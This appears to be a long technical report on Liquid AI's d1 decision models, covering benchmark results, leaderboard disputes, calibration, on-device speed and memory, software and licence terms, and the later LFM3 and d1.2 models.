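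d1-omni-600M's averages also show how it did on the other five datasets. Its seven scores add up to about 549 points, and Civil Comments and PAWS-X account for 175 of them, which leaves an average of 74.7 for the rest. d1-3B's scores add up to about 580. It scored no higher than d1-omni-600M on Civil Comments and PAWS-X, so it must have averaged at least 81.0 on the other five. The larger model was therefore at least six points ahead on those datasets, and the small difference between the overall averages hides this.

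d1-omni-600M may have done so much better on these datasets than on the Index for several reasons. Judging a rude comment or comparing two sentences requires an understanding of the language but few outside facts. These are also traditional tasks for encoders, and Liquid AI had already tested the model's text encoder on sentiment and paraphrase tasks before adding the decision head. The Index covers a much wider range, and a network with 381 million parameters in its body and decision head has little room for the knowledge some Index questions require. Training on similar examples could also have helped with the seven datasets, because developers commonly train on public collections of this kind.

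Part of the contrast may come from the scales. If all seven datasets had yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer, guessing would score 50. On a scale where guessing scores zero, d1-omni-600M's average of 78.4 would become 56.8, and d1-3B's 82.9 would become 65.8. If the Index uses such a scale, d1-omni-600M's score still falls by 41 points between the text datasets and the Index's more varied questions, while d1-3B's falls by 17.

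A company that needs to filter abusive comments in English could reasonably test d1-omni-600M first. d1-3B is the safer starting point for a service that receives new and unrelated questions every week. A developer who read only the text of Liquid AI's Hugging Face post could miss this difference because, as 박정환 points out, the text leaves out the score of 15.95.

### Eleven image benchmarks

d1-3B averaged 74.1 on 11 image benchmarks, and its base model, LFM2.5-VL-3B, averaged 73.9. A difference of 0.2 points is too small to count as an improvement. Suppose each benchmark has 1,000 questions, and on 10% of them one model is right and the other wrong. The difference between the two models then has a standard error of about 1 point on a single benchmark and 0.3 points on the average of 11. A gap of 0.2 could easily arise by chance.

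The result is still useful to developers who already use LFM2.5-VL-3B for tasks like checking whether a parcel is damaged, because they can try d1-3B without expecting a general loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning a network for a new task often damages its existing abilities, and Liquid AI had also averaged the text backbone with a model that had never processed images, but d1-3B was on average as accurate on images as the model it came from.

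The comparison can't isolate the effect of decision training, because Liquid AI made several changes between the two models. It averaged the weights, fine-tuned several copies and merged them. The averaging might have lowered accuracy by two points and the fine-tuning raised it again by the same amount, or neither might have had much effect. To separate these effects, Liquid AI would have to test both the averaged network before fine-tuning and an LFM2.5-VL-3B fine-tuned the same way without averaging.

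An unchanged average can also hide changes on individual benchmarks. If d1-3B gained five points on reading documents and lost five on counting objects, the average would stay the same, but the model would be less useful for counting boxes in a warehouse. The figures also don't measure how the model's probabilities changed. Decision training could have made those probabilities much more reliable without changing which option the model ranks first.

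These averages are not comparable with the scores on Image JevBench, Benchmark Heaven's test for decisions about pictures. In early October, Imajev-4B was the best open model on that test and came second overall with 76.39 points. Jev, which accepted only text, was not included.

### Disputes over the ranking

Sources disagreed in early October about which model led the Decision Index. Blanco (2026), in *Cloudflare lanza Clef, su modelo de decisión open source*, reported on 1 October that Cloudflare's Clef was in first place. According to 박정환's survey, no open model had overtaken Jev by 5 October, although Cloudflare had released Clef's weights. Blanco warns that Clef's performance figures come from Cloudflare. If Cloudflare ran the scoring program itself, as Liquid AI did, its result could differ from the leaderboard's or not appear there.

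Another weakness of public benchmarks is that developers can train their models on them. If a model is trained on the test questions, or on thousands of examples from the same source with the same style and labelling habits, its score would overstate how well it handles a company's own messages. Version 0.2.1 was exposed to this risk because anyone, including Liquid AI, could run its questions.

The maintainers later added private tests, and by 19 October the leaderboard had a "Full" score weighted 20% on public benchmarks, 50% on private tests of the same skills and 30% on private tasks in new subject areas. They adjusted the private results using the scores of 21 unmodified models, presumably so that a harder set of questions would not lower every score.

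The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site written by a language model, objected that only the maintainers can run the private tests. Outsiders can repeat the arithmetic that combines the results, but they can't check the answer key for errors or look for questions that favour one type of model. Publishing the questions would allow these checks, but it would also let developers train on them again. Artificial Analysis (2026) accepted the same trade-off in November, when it raised the private share of its separate decision index from 25% to 45%.

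The private tests changed the ranking less than their 80% share might suggest. The Stochastic Parrot compared the Full ranking with one based on the public benchmarks alone and found a rank correlation of 0.979, where 1 means an identical order. Both rankings had the same model in first place, and seven models appeared in both top tens. However, half of the models moved by six places or more, 52 moved by at least ten, and one moved by 35. Developers can therefore use either ranking to separate strong models from weak ones, but a lead of a few places is not a good reason to choose a model.

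Jev 1.14, the version on the leaderboard in mid-October, was 20th on the public benchmarks with 60.70 points and 13th on the Full score with 61.53. To reach that Full score, it must have averaged about 61.7 on the private tests. Jev did about equally well on both kinds of test, so it rose seven places mainly because competitors close to it did worse on the private ones. Some of the copies may have been trained on material similar to the public benchmarks. The private questions may also suit Jev better.

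Twelve models were now more than 0.9 points ahead of Jev, two weeks after 박정환 had found no open model ahead of it. Part of the change may come from the benchmark, because the Full score uses a different mixture of tests from version 0.2.1. For the same reason, d1-3B's 48.57 can't be placed on the later ranking. Liquid AI could not calculate a Full score itself, because the maintainers would have to run the private tests.

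The leaderboard puts models with similar scores into tie groups, but the boundaries between the groups are somewhat arbitrary. The model garas, with 58.34 points, was in a higher group than Wald-26B-A4B, with 58.29. The Stochastic Parrot counted 29 pairs of neighbours in different groups whose scores were less than 0.9 points apart. If 0.9 points is also the smallest difference version 0.2.1 can detect, d1-3B's gaps to Winnow-12B and Decider 35B-A3B, both about 1.5 points, are large enough to be real, though still small compared with its gap of almost nine points to the best open models.

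### Calibration and speech

High accuracy does not guarantee good calibration, so the two need separate tests. 杨 describes the open models' probabilities as calibrated but gives no calibration error for either model. The calibration errors that Liquid AI published in November are for hosted models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had the largest, at 7.2 percentage points, followed by Perplexity's Decider v1.3 at 3.7 and Jev 1.14 at 2.7, while Liquid AI's own d1.2 had an error of 1.2. These figures can't be applied to d1-3B or d1-omni-600M, which have different weights. Calibration also needs checking in d1-3B because it was made by merging checkpoints, and averaging weights does not improve calibration in the way that an ensemble does.

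A developer can often correct an overconfident model without any training. In *temperature scaling*, the software divides the raw scores by a number T before it applies softmax. Suppose a model's answers to yes-or-no questions are right only 79% of the time when it gives them a probability of 0.9. At that probability, the two raw scores differ by 2.20. Dividing them by a T of 1.66 reduces the difference to 1.32, which gives a probability of 0.79. The same T turns 0.99 into 0.94. The most probable answer stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

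The developer chooses T using a few hundred cases with known answers, but a single value can't correct every kind of error. For example, a T of 1.66 changes a probability of 0.1 to 0.21. If the model's low probabilities were already accurate and only the high ones were too high, as in the spam filter at the beginning, the correction would make the low ones inaccurate. Adjusting the high and low probabilities separately would then be better.

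Speech is the least documented of the three kinds of input. 杨 reports averages for text and images but no score for d1-omni-600M on recordings, and the three leaderboards in 박정환's survey cover decisions about text or pictures. In November, Liquid AI tested the audio skills of its newer hosted models on collections of environmental sounds and of speech in 43 languages. Neither would suit d1-omni-600M, because its speech training covered English requests to an assistant. A more suitable test would use recordings of such requests from many speakers, pair each recording with a question and a fixed list of answers, and compare the model with a transcription system followed by a text classifier.

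## Running the models locally: speed, memory, software and licence

Liquid AI timed d1-3B on three of NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras. One question took 16 milliseconds on the AGX Thor, 26 on the older AGX Orin and 50 on the much cheaper Orin Nano. Three questions in one request took 20 milliseconds on the Thor, whereas three separate requests would have taken 48. Each extra question added about 2 milliseconds because the network processes the shared state only once.

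A camera recording at 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds. If each further question also takes 2 milliseconds, the Thor could answer nine in that time. The AGX Orin would have 7 milliseconds left after one question, and the Orin Nano could process only every second frame.

These times probably apply to short text questions, since images take much longer. Users with an RTX 3060, a mid-range desktop graphics card, measured 25 milliseconds for one question, 38 for three and 146 with an image. The image added about 120 milliseconds. The Orin Nano has less computing power than this card, so its time of 50 milliseconds probably doesn't include an image of similar size.

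The RTX 3060 takes 146 milliseconds per picture, so it can process almost seven a second. That is too slow to check every frame of a video but fast enough for many inspection tasks. For example, a parcel on a conveyor belt moving at half a metre per second travels about 7 centimetres between checks.

Long texts also take more time. The network performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, which comes to about 5 billion per token in d1-3B's text layers. A graphics card that sustains 20 trillion operations per second needs about 24 milliseconds for 100 tokens and almost a second for 4,000. Developers who plan to submit long reports should time d1-3B on inputs of that length.

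### Precision and the RTX 4090

For short inputs, the time a pass takes depends mainly on how fast the processor can read the weights from memory. A text question skips the image encoder and needs only a few rows of the vocabulary table, which leaves about 2.4 billion parameters to read. At 16 bits each, they take up 4.9 gigabytes. Dividing this by the memory bandwidth in NVIDIA's specifications gives the shortest possible time for a pass at that precision.

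| Processor | Memory speed | Shortest possible time at 16 bits | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Thor | 273 GB/s | 18 ms | 16 ms |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 205 GB/s | 24 ms | 26 ms |
| Jetson Orin Nano, fastest mode | 102 GB/s | 48 ms | 50 ms |
| RTX 3060 | 360 GB/s | 14 ms | 25 ms |
| RTX 4090 | 1,008 GB/s | 5 ms | 8 or 16 ms |

The Thor's time is below the minimum for 16-bit weights, which suggests that Liquid AI rounded them to fewer bits for that test. It may have done the same on the two Orin boards, because programs rarely read memory at its full specified speed.

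Reports give two different times for the RTX 4090, a much faster desktop card. DoNews' *Liquid AI发布d1系列开放权重决策模型*, a news item written by a language model, gives 8 milliseconds, while others give 16. The lower figure is more plausible because the RTX 4090 reads memory almost four times as fast as the Thor, which takes 16 milliseconds for the same question. The higher figure may be the Thor's result attributed to the wrong processor. The headline of IT之家's *Liquid AI开源d1系列决策模型* (2026) also gives 8 milliseconds per decision, and 杨 describes this as the lowest time for a single question. A phone or a Jetson board is unlikely to be that fast.

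There are no published processing times for d1-omni-600M. Its shared body has less than a sixth as many parameters as d1-3B's text layers, so it is probably faster on short texts. Only a test on the intended device would show how long the model takes to process a recording.

### A game of Snake

In a game of Snake, where the player steers a snake towards apples without hitting a wall or its own body, d1-3B collected 86 apples and OpenAI's Decisions API collected 3. Each call took 8 milliseconds with d1-3B and 345 milliseconds with the API.

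If the snake keeps moving while the program waits for an answer, a good decision can arrive too late. Suppose the snake moves ten squares per second. With d1-3B, the answer arrives long before the snake reaches the next square. With the API, the snake moves three squares before the answer arrives, and even a perfect player would crash often with that delay, because "turn left" may have been right at the old position but fatal at the new one.

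The result therefore mainly reflects response time. To compare the models' judgement, a tester could pause the game until each answer arrives and count apples eaten per thousand moves. Even then, Snake would be a narrow test, because a short conventional program can play perfectly on most boards by following a fixed route through every square.

A delay of a third of a second matters for a robot arm or a game, where the situation changes within a fraction of a second, but a customer will not notice it when a complaint is being sent to the right department.

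### Memory

At two bytes per parameter, d1-3B's 3.12 billion parameters take up 6.24 gigabytes. This agrees with the roughly 6 gigabytes that users measured on the RTX 3060. A long input needs some extra memory for intermediate results.

The Orin Nano has 8 gigabytes of memory, which the model shares with the operating system and other programs. *Benchmarking Nemotron 3 Nano 4B on the Jetson Orin Nano Super* (Antwon, 2026) found that a model with 4 billion parameters did not fit on this board without *quantisation* (storing the weights with fewer bits). At 16 bits, d1-3B would leave less than 2 gigabytes for everything else, so quantising it is sensible too.

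Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scale for each. If a block's scale sets its values 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.34 is rounded to 0.3. Four bits per parameter would reduce d1-3B to 1.56 gigabytes, but the scales also take up space. Liquid AI says its 1.7-billion-parameter text model LFM3-1.7B fits in about 1 gigabyte at 4-bit precision, which works out to about 4.7 bits per parameter. At that rate, d1-3B would need 1.8 gigabytes.

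A developer should allow for more memory than this. Keeping the image encoder at 16 bits to protect its accuracy would bring the total to about 2.4 gigabytes, not counting working memory. Liquid AI says the similarly sized base model LFM2.5-VL-3B runs in under 3.3 gigabytes.

The 16-bit weights of d1-omni-600M take up 1.17 gigabytes, and the 8-bit weights about 0.6. Liquid AI provides no 4-bit version in GGUF, the file format the program llama.cpp uses. A 4-bit version would save only about 0.3 gigabytes more, which matters little on most phones.

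Quantisation also changes the probabilities slightly. Suppose d1-3B gives a message a spam probability of 0.86, just above the deletion threshold of 0.85. If rounding reduces the difference between the two raw scores by 0.2, the probability falls to 0.83 and the filter delivers the message. Developers should check calibration and choose thresholds with the quantised file they intend to use.

### Transformers and llama.cpp

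Developers can load both models with Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library, which downloads the weights, builds the network and gives access to its internal values. Liquid AI recommends the library for research and experiments, preferably on a graphics processor.

The loading command in the model card for *d1-2B*, a later Liquid AI decision model, sets `trust_remote_code=True`. This setting lets Transformers download Python files from the model's page and run them on the developer's computer. A new kind of model may need this because Transformers does not yet contain the code for its layers or outputs.

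The downloaded code runs with the same permissions as the developer's own program. It could read customer files, copy passwords for other services, delete data or send information over the internet. The weights are less risky if they come in the *safetensors* format, which stores numbers and descriptions of their layout but no executable code. Even if a developer trusts Liquid AI, someone could take over its Hugging Face account and replace the Python files.

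Developers can reduce this risk by reading the files and telling Transformers to use that specific version. Later changes on the model's page then have no effect until developers have checked them. Running the model in an isolated environment without passwords or internet access limits the damage if they miss something.

The alternative is llama.cpp, which supported the models from the first day, according to 杨. It runs open-weight models on ordinary processors as well as graphics cards. Its own code contains the operations the networks need, so it does not run Python files from the model's page. The developer still has to trust llama.cpp and keep it up to date, because a manipulated model file could exploit a bug in it.

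llama.cpp downloads a second file with the image-processing parts of Liquid AI's vision-language models, according to the company's guide, *llama.cpp*. The guide also lists settings for temperature, maximum reply length and repetition, which apply only to models that generate text.

Developers can also run d1-omni-600M on computers with Apple's own processors using the program mlx-vlm, for which Liquid AI offers 8-bit and 16-bit model files. According to Liquid AI's *Text Models*, its API requires an access key, but local versions of its models do not.

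### Local model or hosted service

Running the models locally keeps the state on the device, so a clinic can sort patients' messages or a factory can process photos of an unreleased product without sending the data to another company. The clinic still has to protect the computer and follow privacy law. A local model also works without an internet connection, for example on a ship or in a tractor.

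The saving from running a model locally depends on volume. From 5 October, the hosted d1 cost $0.04 per million input tokens, according to 박정환. A company that classifies 10,000 messages a day, at 400 tokens each, would pay 16 cents a day, or $58 a year. Running an Orin Nano all day at 25 watts costs about 12 cents if electricity is 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At a saving of 4 cents a day, the company would need 17 years to recover the price of the board, which Antwon puts at $250.

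A camera can produce far more requests. At one 400-token request per second, the hosted d1 would cost $1.38 a day. After electricity costs, the board would pay for itself in about 200 days if it could process the pictures fast enough. This assumes that the service counts pictures the same way d1-3B does. At the $0.02 that Liquid AI charged for d1.2 in November, this would take over 14 months. The developer would also have to install the board, update its software and replace it if it failed.

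If each compressed picture is 50 kilobytes, sending one per second uses 4.3 gigabytes of data a day. This hardly matters on an office connection but could be expensive over a mobile network.

The local model's lower accuracy can easily outweigh these savings. If the hosted d1's eleven-point lead on the Decision Index means two more correct decisions in every hundred, the local model would misdirect 200 more of the 10,000 daily messages. At 10 cents of staff time each, those errors would cost $20 a day, compared with 16 cents for the API. A company with ordinary text messages, a reliable connection and no objection to sending data to an outside service should therefore test the hosted model first.

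The two models might make almost the same number of errors on a narrow task. Testing them on a few hundred messages with known answers can give a first indication, but reliably measuring a two-point difference takes a larger sample. A developer could let d1-3B handle the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to the hosted model. That would lower the cost and recover some of the accuracy, but the doubtful messages would leave the device.

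A downloaded model also stays the same until the user replaces it, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a hosted one. A company that has spent weeks choosing thresholds may care more about this stability than about token prices.

### The LFM Open License

Both models use the LFM Open License v1.0, which Liquid AI based on Apache 2.0, a widely used open-source licence, with an added revenue limit. Companies with annual revenue below $10 million may use, change and distribute the models commercially for free. Companies above that limit need a commercial licence, but Liquid AI's *LFM License* doesn't give a price.

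박정환 points out that Liquid AI's blog post describes the models as available without restriction, which conflicts with this limit. The licence contains the actual terms, so a large company should not rely on the blog post. Liquid AI's *Build with Liquid* is clearer and offers the models free to businesses below $10 million. In its entry *LFM Open License v1.0*, the independent licence database ScanCode LicenseDB classifies the licence as "Source-available", which means people can inspect the material but use it only under certain restrictions.

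The revenue of related companies also counts toward the limit. If a corporation with $500 million in sales owns 60% of a start-up with $1 million in sales, the start-up is over the limit. Commercial use includes any use for direct or indirect commercial advantage, so sorting a company's own mail can count as commercial even if nobody pays for the service. In an explanation updated on 15 October, Liquid AI says companies of any size may use the models for internal research, testing and evaluation.

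The revenue limit also applies separately to each customer. A camera manufacturer with $4 million in revenue may install d1-3B in its cameras and sell them, but a supermarket chain with $2 billion in revenue needs its own commercial licence to use those cameras in its shops. The manufacturer should check whether a customer needs a licence before the sale, or ask Liquid AI for a licence that covers its customers.

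Qualified non-profit organisations are exempt from the limit for research and non-commercial purposes. *Build with Liquid* goes further and says research, education and non-profit use are always free. But Liquid AI confirms in its explanation that a for-profit school using the models commercially is subject to the same limit as any other company.

Developers may fine-tune the models and keep the results private. If they distribute a model, they have to include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark any files they changed. They can add their own terms to a modified version, but customers still need to comply with Liquid AI's revenue limit.

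A company loses its right to use the models commercially, including versions it has fine-tuned itself, when it reaches $10 million in annual revenue. The licence does not specify which twelve months count, so the date may be open to dispute. Breaking the terms ends the licence immediately, and the company then has to stop using the models and delete all its copies. A growing company would be better off negotiating a price with Liquid AI, or testing a replacement, before its product depends on d1-3B.

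## Late October and November 2026: the models that followed

Twenty days after releasing d1-3B and d1-omni-600M, Liquid AI introduced LFM3, a new generation of six open-weight models with around 2 billion parameters each. Two of them, d1-2B and d1-omni-2B, are decision models. In November, the company added audio input and five new answer types to its hosted models.

### LFM3 and sliding-window attention

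Liquid AI trained the shared text backbone, LFM3-1.7B-Base, on 22 trillion tokens. For the last 3.5 trillion, it used more carefully selected data, with a larger share showing agents using tools. The backbone has 24 layers: 13 gated short convolutions, five layers of sliding-window attention and six of global attention, which can reach every earlier token. LFM2.5-2.6B has 22 convolution layers and eight of global attention.

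In a sliding-window layer, each token compares its query only with the keys of the most recent 256 tokens. An 8,000-token input requires about 2 million comparisons, compared with 32 million in a global layer. A convolution takes even less computation, but its mixing weights depend only on distance, while attention weights depend on how well two tokens match. In "The parcel for Ms Okoye arrived on Tuesday, but it was torn", an attention layer can link "it" to "parcel" and largely ignore the words between them.

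The new layers also carry information further. Each LFM3 convolution covers seven tokens instead of three, so it reaches back six. Together, the 13 convolutions and five sliding-window layers can carry information back 13 × 6 + 5 × 255 = 1,353 tokens, or about 1,000 words of English. The convolutions in LFM2.5-2.6B together reach back 44 tokens. For anything further back, such as a refund request at the start of a long email thread, LFM3 still needs its six global layers.

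Liquid AI tried several replacements for some of the convolutions, and sliding-window attention gave the best balance of quality and speed. Adjusted for parameter count, LFM3-1.7B is as fast as LFM2-1.2B on short prompts and about 25% faster with 8,000 tokens of input.

Another change could help when developers store the model with fewer bits. Attention weights always add up to one, so an attention head (one set of queries) produces an output even when no earlier token is relevant. LFM3 multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which can switch the head off. According to Liquid AI, this can suppress extreme intermediate values. Those values make rounding less accurate because one very large number widens the rounding steps for all the numbers that share its scale.

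LFM3-1.7B averages 49.37 across Liquid AI's text benchmarks, compared with 31.55 for LFM2.5-2.6B, which has over 50% more parameters. Much of the gain comes from tasks with many steps.

| Benchmark | What it tests | LFM3-1.7B | LFM2.5-2.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Long tasks in business software | 41.29 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real programs | 43.40 | 18.00 |
| BFCL V4 | Calling functions correctly | 71.39 | 55.89 |
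| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 96.66 | 95.39 |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions answered correctly | 7.07 | 8.75 |

A decision model answers in one pass, so it can't use most of the skills behind the first two gains. The last row is more relevant because knowledge was d1-3B's weak point. LFM3-1.7B has slightly less knowledge than LFM2.5-2.6B but is much better at declining to answer. It gave wrong answers to about 7% of the factual questions, compared with about 42% for LFM2.5-2.6B. A decision model built on LFM3 may not choose "none of these" as readily, because that depends on its own training.

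### d1-2B and d1-omni-2B

Liquid AI made d1-2B and d1-omni-2B from LFM3's vision and omni models, respectively. The omni model handles text, images and audio. Both successors share the LFM3 backbone, whereas the October models were built differently, d1-3B on a decoder and d1-omni-600M on a bidirectional encoder.

| | d1-3B | d1-2B | d1-omni-600M | d1-omni-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.12 billion | about 2 billion | 587 million | about 2 billion |
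| Weights at 16 bits | 6.2 GB | about 4 GB | 1.2 GB | about 4 GB |
| Text backbone | LFM2.5 | LFM3 | LFM2.5 encoder | LFM3 |
| Input | text, images | text, images | text with an image or speech | text, images, audio |

d1-2B, the successor to d1-3B, is about a third smaller. At 16 bits, it would leave about 4 gigabytes free on a Jetson Orin Nano with 8 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as d1-3B would. It should also be faster on short texts, where reading the weights from memory takes most of the time. If the time falls in proportion to the size of the text backbone, a question that took d1-3B 50 milliseconds on that board would take d1-2B about 32.

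By contrast, d1-omni-2B is more than three times as large as d1-omni-600M, so it will probably be slower, and a device with only 2 gigabytes of free memory can't hold it at 16 bits. A developer who chose d1-omni-600M for its size may have to quantise the successor or keep the old model.

The October restriction on fine-tuning is clearly gone. Liquid AI documented no way to fine-tune d1-omni-600M, but developers can fine-tune every LFM3 model on a single graphics processor. A company with recordings of German complaints could therefore adapt d1-omni-2B to them. An omni model normally accepts a picture and a recording together. If d1-omni-2B does, requests would no longer be limited to one or the other.

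Liquid AI lists 16 languages for d1-2B and labels it for classification and extraction, which means picking values out of the input. Accuracy can still be much lower in a listed language than in English, so a company should test the model on its own messages in each language it needs. The licence is the same as in October, including the $10 million revenue limit.

LFM3's text model accepts up to 256,000 tokens, but the decision models may not have the same limit. In the previous generation, LFM2.5-2.6B accepted 131,072 tokens, while the vision model and d1-3B accepted 32,768 despite sharing its layer design.

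### Audio and five new answer types

On 16 November, Liquid AI released d1.2 and d1.2-ultra, available only through its API. Both accept audio, so a developer can ask whether a siren is audible in a recording or submit the question as speech. In Liquid AI's tests on recordings kept out of training, the models answered 95% to 97% of questions correctly. They had to identify a sound or one of 43 spoken languages, either by choosing from three to six options or by answering yes or no. Some options were easy to confuse, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Recognising a language is much easier than understanding a request in it, so these results don't show how well the models would route spoken complaints.

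Le Fil IA's *Liquid AI lance d1.2 et d1.2-ultra, des modèles de décision omnimodaux* (2026), a news item written by AI agents, reports that d1.2 and d1.2-ultra accept up to 65,536 tokens per question and that a second of audio counts as ten tokens. A five-minute phone call therefore takes 3,000 tokens and costs 0.006 cents with d1.2. The earlier d1-omni-600M accepts only 30 seconds of audio at a time.

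The new answer types go beyond Noul, Choice and Score:

- The model can read a text, number or date from the input.
- It can find every passage of a given kind, such as all personal data in a note.
- It can draw a rectangle around one object in a picture, or around every object of a kind.
- It can estimate a number and give a range, such as 12 people, with a range of 10 to 14.
- It can select several options from a list, each with its own probability.

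For example, Liquid AI's sample invoice has a total of "1 234,50 EUR" and a due date of "03/04/2026 (day/month/year)". The developer asks for the issuer, total, due date and VAT. The model should return the number 1234.50 and the date 3 April, with the characters it read them from. The VAT isn't on the invoice, so the model should return "not found" for it.

The developer no longer has to list every permitted answer in advance, which would be impossible for invoice totals. A model can produce such answers without writing text by scoring every position in a document as a possible start or end of the passage. The software then takes the best-scoring pair and converts the characters between them into a number or date. Errors are also easier to find, because a clerk can see from the returned characters whether the model took the total or the subtotal.

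No public benchmark covers these tasks, so Liquid AI built its own tests from parts of public datasets that it had kept out of training.

| What the model has to do | d1.2 | d1.2-ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Read an amount or other detail on a receipt | 96% | 98% |
| Find all personal data: precision | 92% | 94% |
| Find all personal data: recall | 88% | 93% |
| Locate a described object in a photo | 94% | 94% |
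| Count the objects in a photo, to within one | 92% | 93% |
| Select all the listed objects that a photo shows | 90% | 87% |

*Precision* is the share of marked passages that are personal data, and *recall* is the share of all personal data that the model finds. Recall matters more for a hospital that removes names before sharing its notes. If the notes contain 1,000 pieces of personal data, d1.2-ultra leaves about 70 visible and d1.2 about 120, so either model's output needs a second check.

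The counting result is less impressive than it looks if most of the photos show only a few objects, because answers of 1, 2 and 3 all pass for a photo with two dogs. The test also doesn't measure whether the true number falls within the model's range. The cheaper model did better at selecting every object, so d1.2-ultra may not be the better choice for every task.

Le Fil IA also reports that Liquid AI deprecated its earlier hosted models, d1, d1.1 and d1-ultra. Liquid AI had fully launched the hosted d1 only six weeks earlier, and developers who had set thresholds for it now had to set them again for a new model.

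### A calibration test with 22,505 questions

Liquid AI compared the calibration of five hosted models on 22,505 questions from 13 benchmarks, all of which every model answered. The calibration error was lowest for d1.2-ultra, at 0.8 percentage points, and highest for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, at 7.2. The error for d1.2 was 1.2 points.

An error of 0.8 is close to the smallest that such a test can measure. With ten bins of about 2,250 answers each, chance alone would move the observed frequency in a perfectly calibrated model's 80% bin by an average of about 0.7 points. The gap between the two Liquid AI models therefore matters little in practice, but chance can't explain the error of 7.2.

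A more serious concern is that Liquid AI chose the benchmarks itself. If it also trained its models on similar material, they could make many more errors on a customer's messages than on the benchmarks. A test by an outside organisation, with questions the company has never seen, is better evidence.

### How Artificial Analysis scores decision models

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs an index of this kind, Decision Index v2.1, which combines six tests that the company runs itself. It is a separate benchmark from the community's Decision Index 0.2.1, despite the shared name.

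| Test | Weight | Content |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Paperclip | 30% | Decisions and facts from 1,500 CVs, receipts, invoices and research papers |
| EvalSafe-O*NET-AA | 15% | Judgements about workplace documents, based on a TypeSafe AI test |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | 15% | Factual knowledge, with an "I don't know" option |
| HLE-MultiChoice | 15% | Very hard exam questions, with an option to decline |
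| AA-Symmetry | 15% | Consistency when the wording or order changes |
| When2Call | 10% | Tool calling |

On AA-Paperclip, a model passes a document only if all 15 of its answers are right. Artificial Analysis found that Nace AI's Drex Max v1.1 got 97% of single answers right but passed only 63% of documents. Independent errors would produce that result, since 0.97 to the 15th power is about 0.63. The document pass rate is the more useful figure for a company that wants to process invoices without human checks.

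Five of the six tests use a *Decision Score*, which depends on the probability p that the model gives its chosen answer. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question scores

50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

A right answer scores 99.5 at 0.9 confidence and 92 at 0.6. A wrong answer scores 9.5 at 0.9 and 32 at 0.6.

The formula is based on how software uses probabilities. A program might act when p is above a threshold t and otherwise pass the case to a person. If acting gains 1 − t when the answer is right and loses t when it is wrong, the program should act exactly when the chance of being right is above t. Different companies need different thresholds, so the index averages the result over all values of t from 0 to 1. That average is pc − p²/2, and multiplying it by 100 and adding 50 gives the Decision Score.

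A less accurate model can get the same Decision Score as a more accurate one. Celeris-1.1 Decision and Cloudflare's Clef both scored 54.5, although Clef passed 36% of the AA-Paperclip documents and Celeris only 24%. Clef was far more overconfident, with a Brier score of 0.27 against 0.15 for Celeris.

A model with no confidence in any of its answers would score 50, so both were only slightly better than one that passed every document to a person. A model can therefore raise its score by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) describes a model that improved on the hard exam questions by attempting 22% of them instead of 50%. Its accuracy fell from 9% to 2%, but it made far fewer wrong choices. Declining is sensible when the software can fall back on a person, but it is useless for a program that has to answer by itself.

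On AA-Symmetry, a question scores zero if the model's preferred option changes between versions. Otherwise, the more that option's probability changes, the lower the score. For example, a model choosing which of three teams should receive a message scores 85 out of 100 if it gives its preferred team a probability of 0.8, then 0.7 after the options are reordered. To prevent this kind of instability, Liquid AI shuffled the options when training d1-3B.

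d1.2-ultra scored 75 on the index, the highest score for a decision model at the time and two points above the previous best. d1.2 scored 69. Liquid AI writes that no model scores higher than d1.2-ultra at any price, but this can hold only among decision models. A week earlier, on the almost identical version 2, the chat models Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna had scored 77 and 76 at their highest reasoning settings. They were much slower and more expensive. Luna took 11.34 seconds per task and cost $1,530 per million tasks, compared with 0.275 seconds and $102 for Drex Max v1.1.

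Price per token can be a poor guide to cost per task here too. GLiDE v1.2, from Fastino Labs, cost only a third more per token than Drex Max v1.1 but almost eight times as much per task, because it processed and billed for the document again with every question. An AA-Paperclip document took about 63,000 tokens with GLiDE and 9,000 with Drex Max.

These scores are not comparable with d1-3B's 48.57, which Liquid AI measured itself on the community index, a combination of 38 public benchmarks. On the Artificial Analysis scale, 48.57 would be worse than the 50 that a model gets on most of the tests by reporting no confidence. The 26-point gap between d1-3B and d1.2-ultra therefore does not show how much better the hosted model is.

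### The lead changes hands

d1.2-ultra held first place for less than two weeks. Blanco (2026), in *Liquid AI d1.3-ultra*, reports that Liquid AI released its successor on 27 November and that it led 27 decision models with 76.4 points. Bison 31B was practically level with it but cost $345 per million tasks, compared with $133 for d1.3-ultra.

On 7 December, Subquadratic's SubQ Snap 1.3 moved ahead with 77 points, up from its predecessor's 73, at a cost of $137 per million tasks. Most of the improvement came from answering more consistently and passing more documents; its all-correct rate on AA-Paperclip rose from 62% to 69%. Snap 1.3 and d1.3-ultra both averaged 64 on accuracy and the other measures that ignore confidence.
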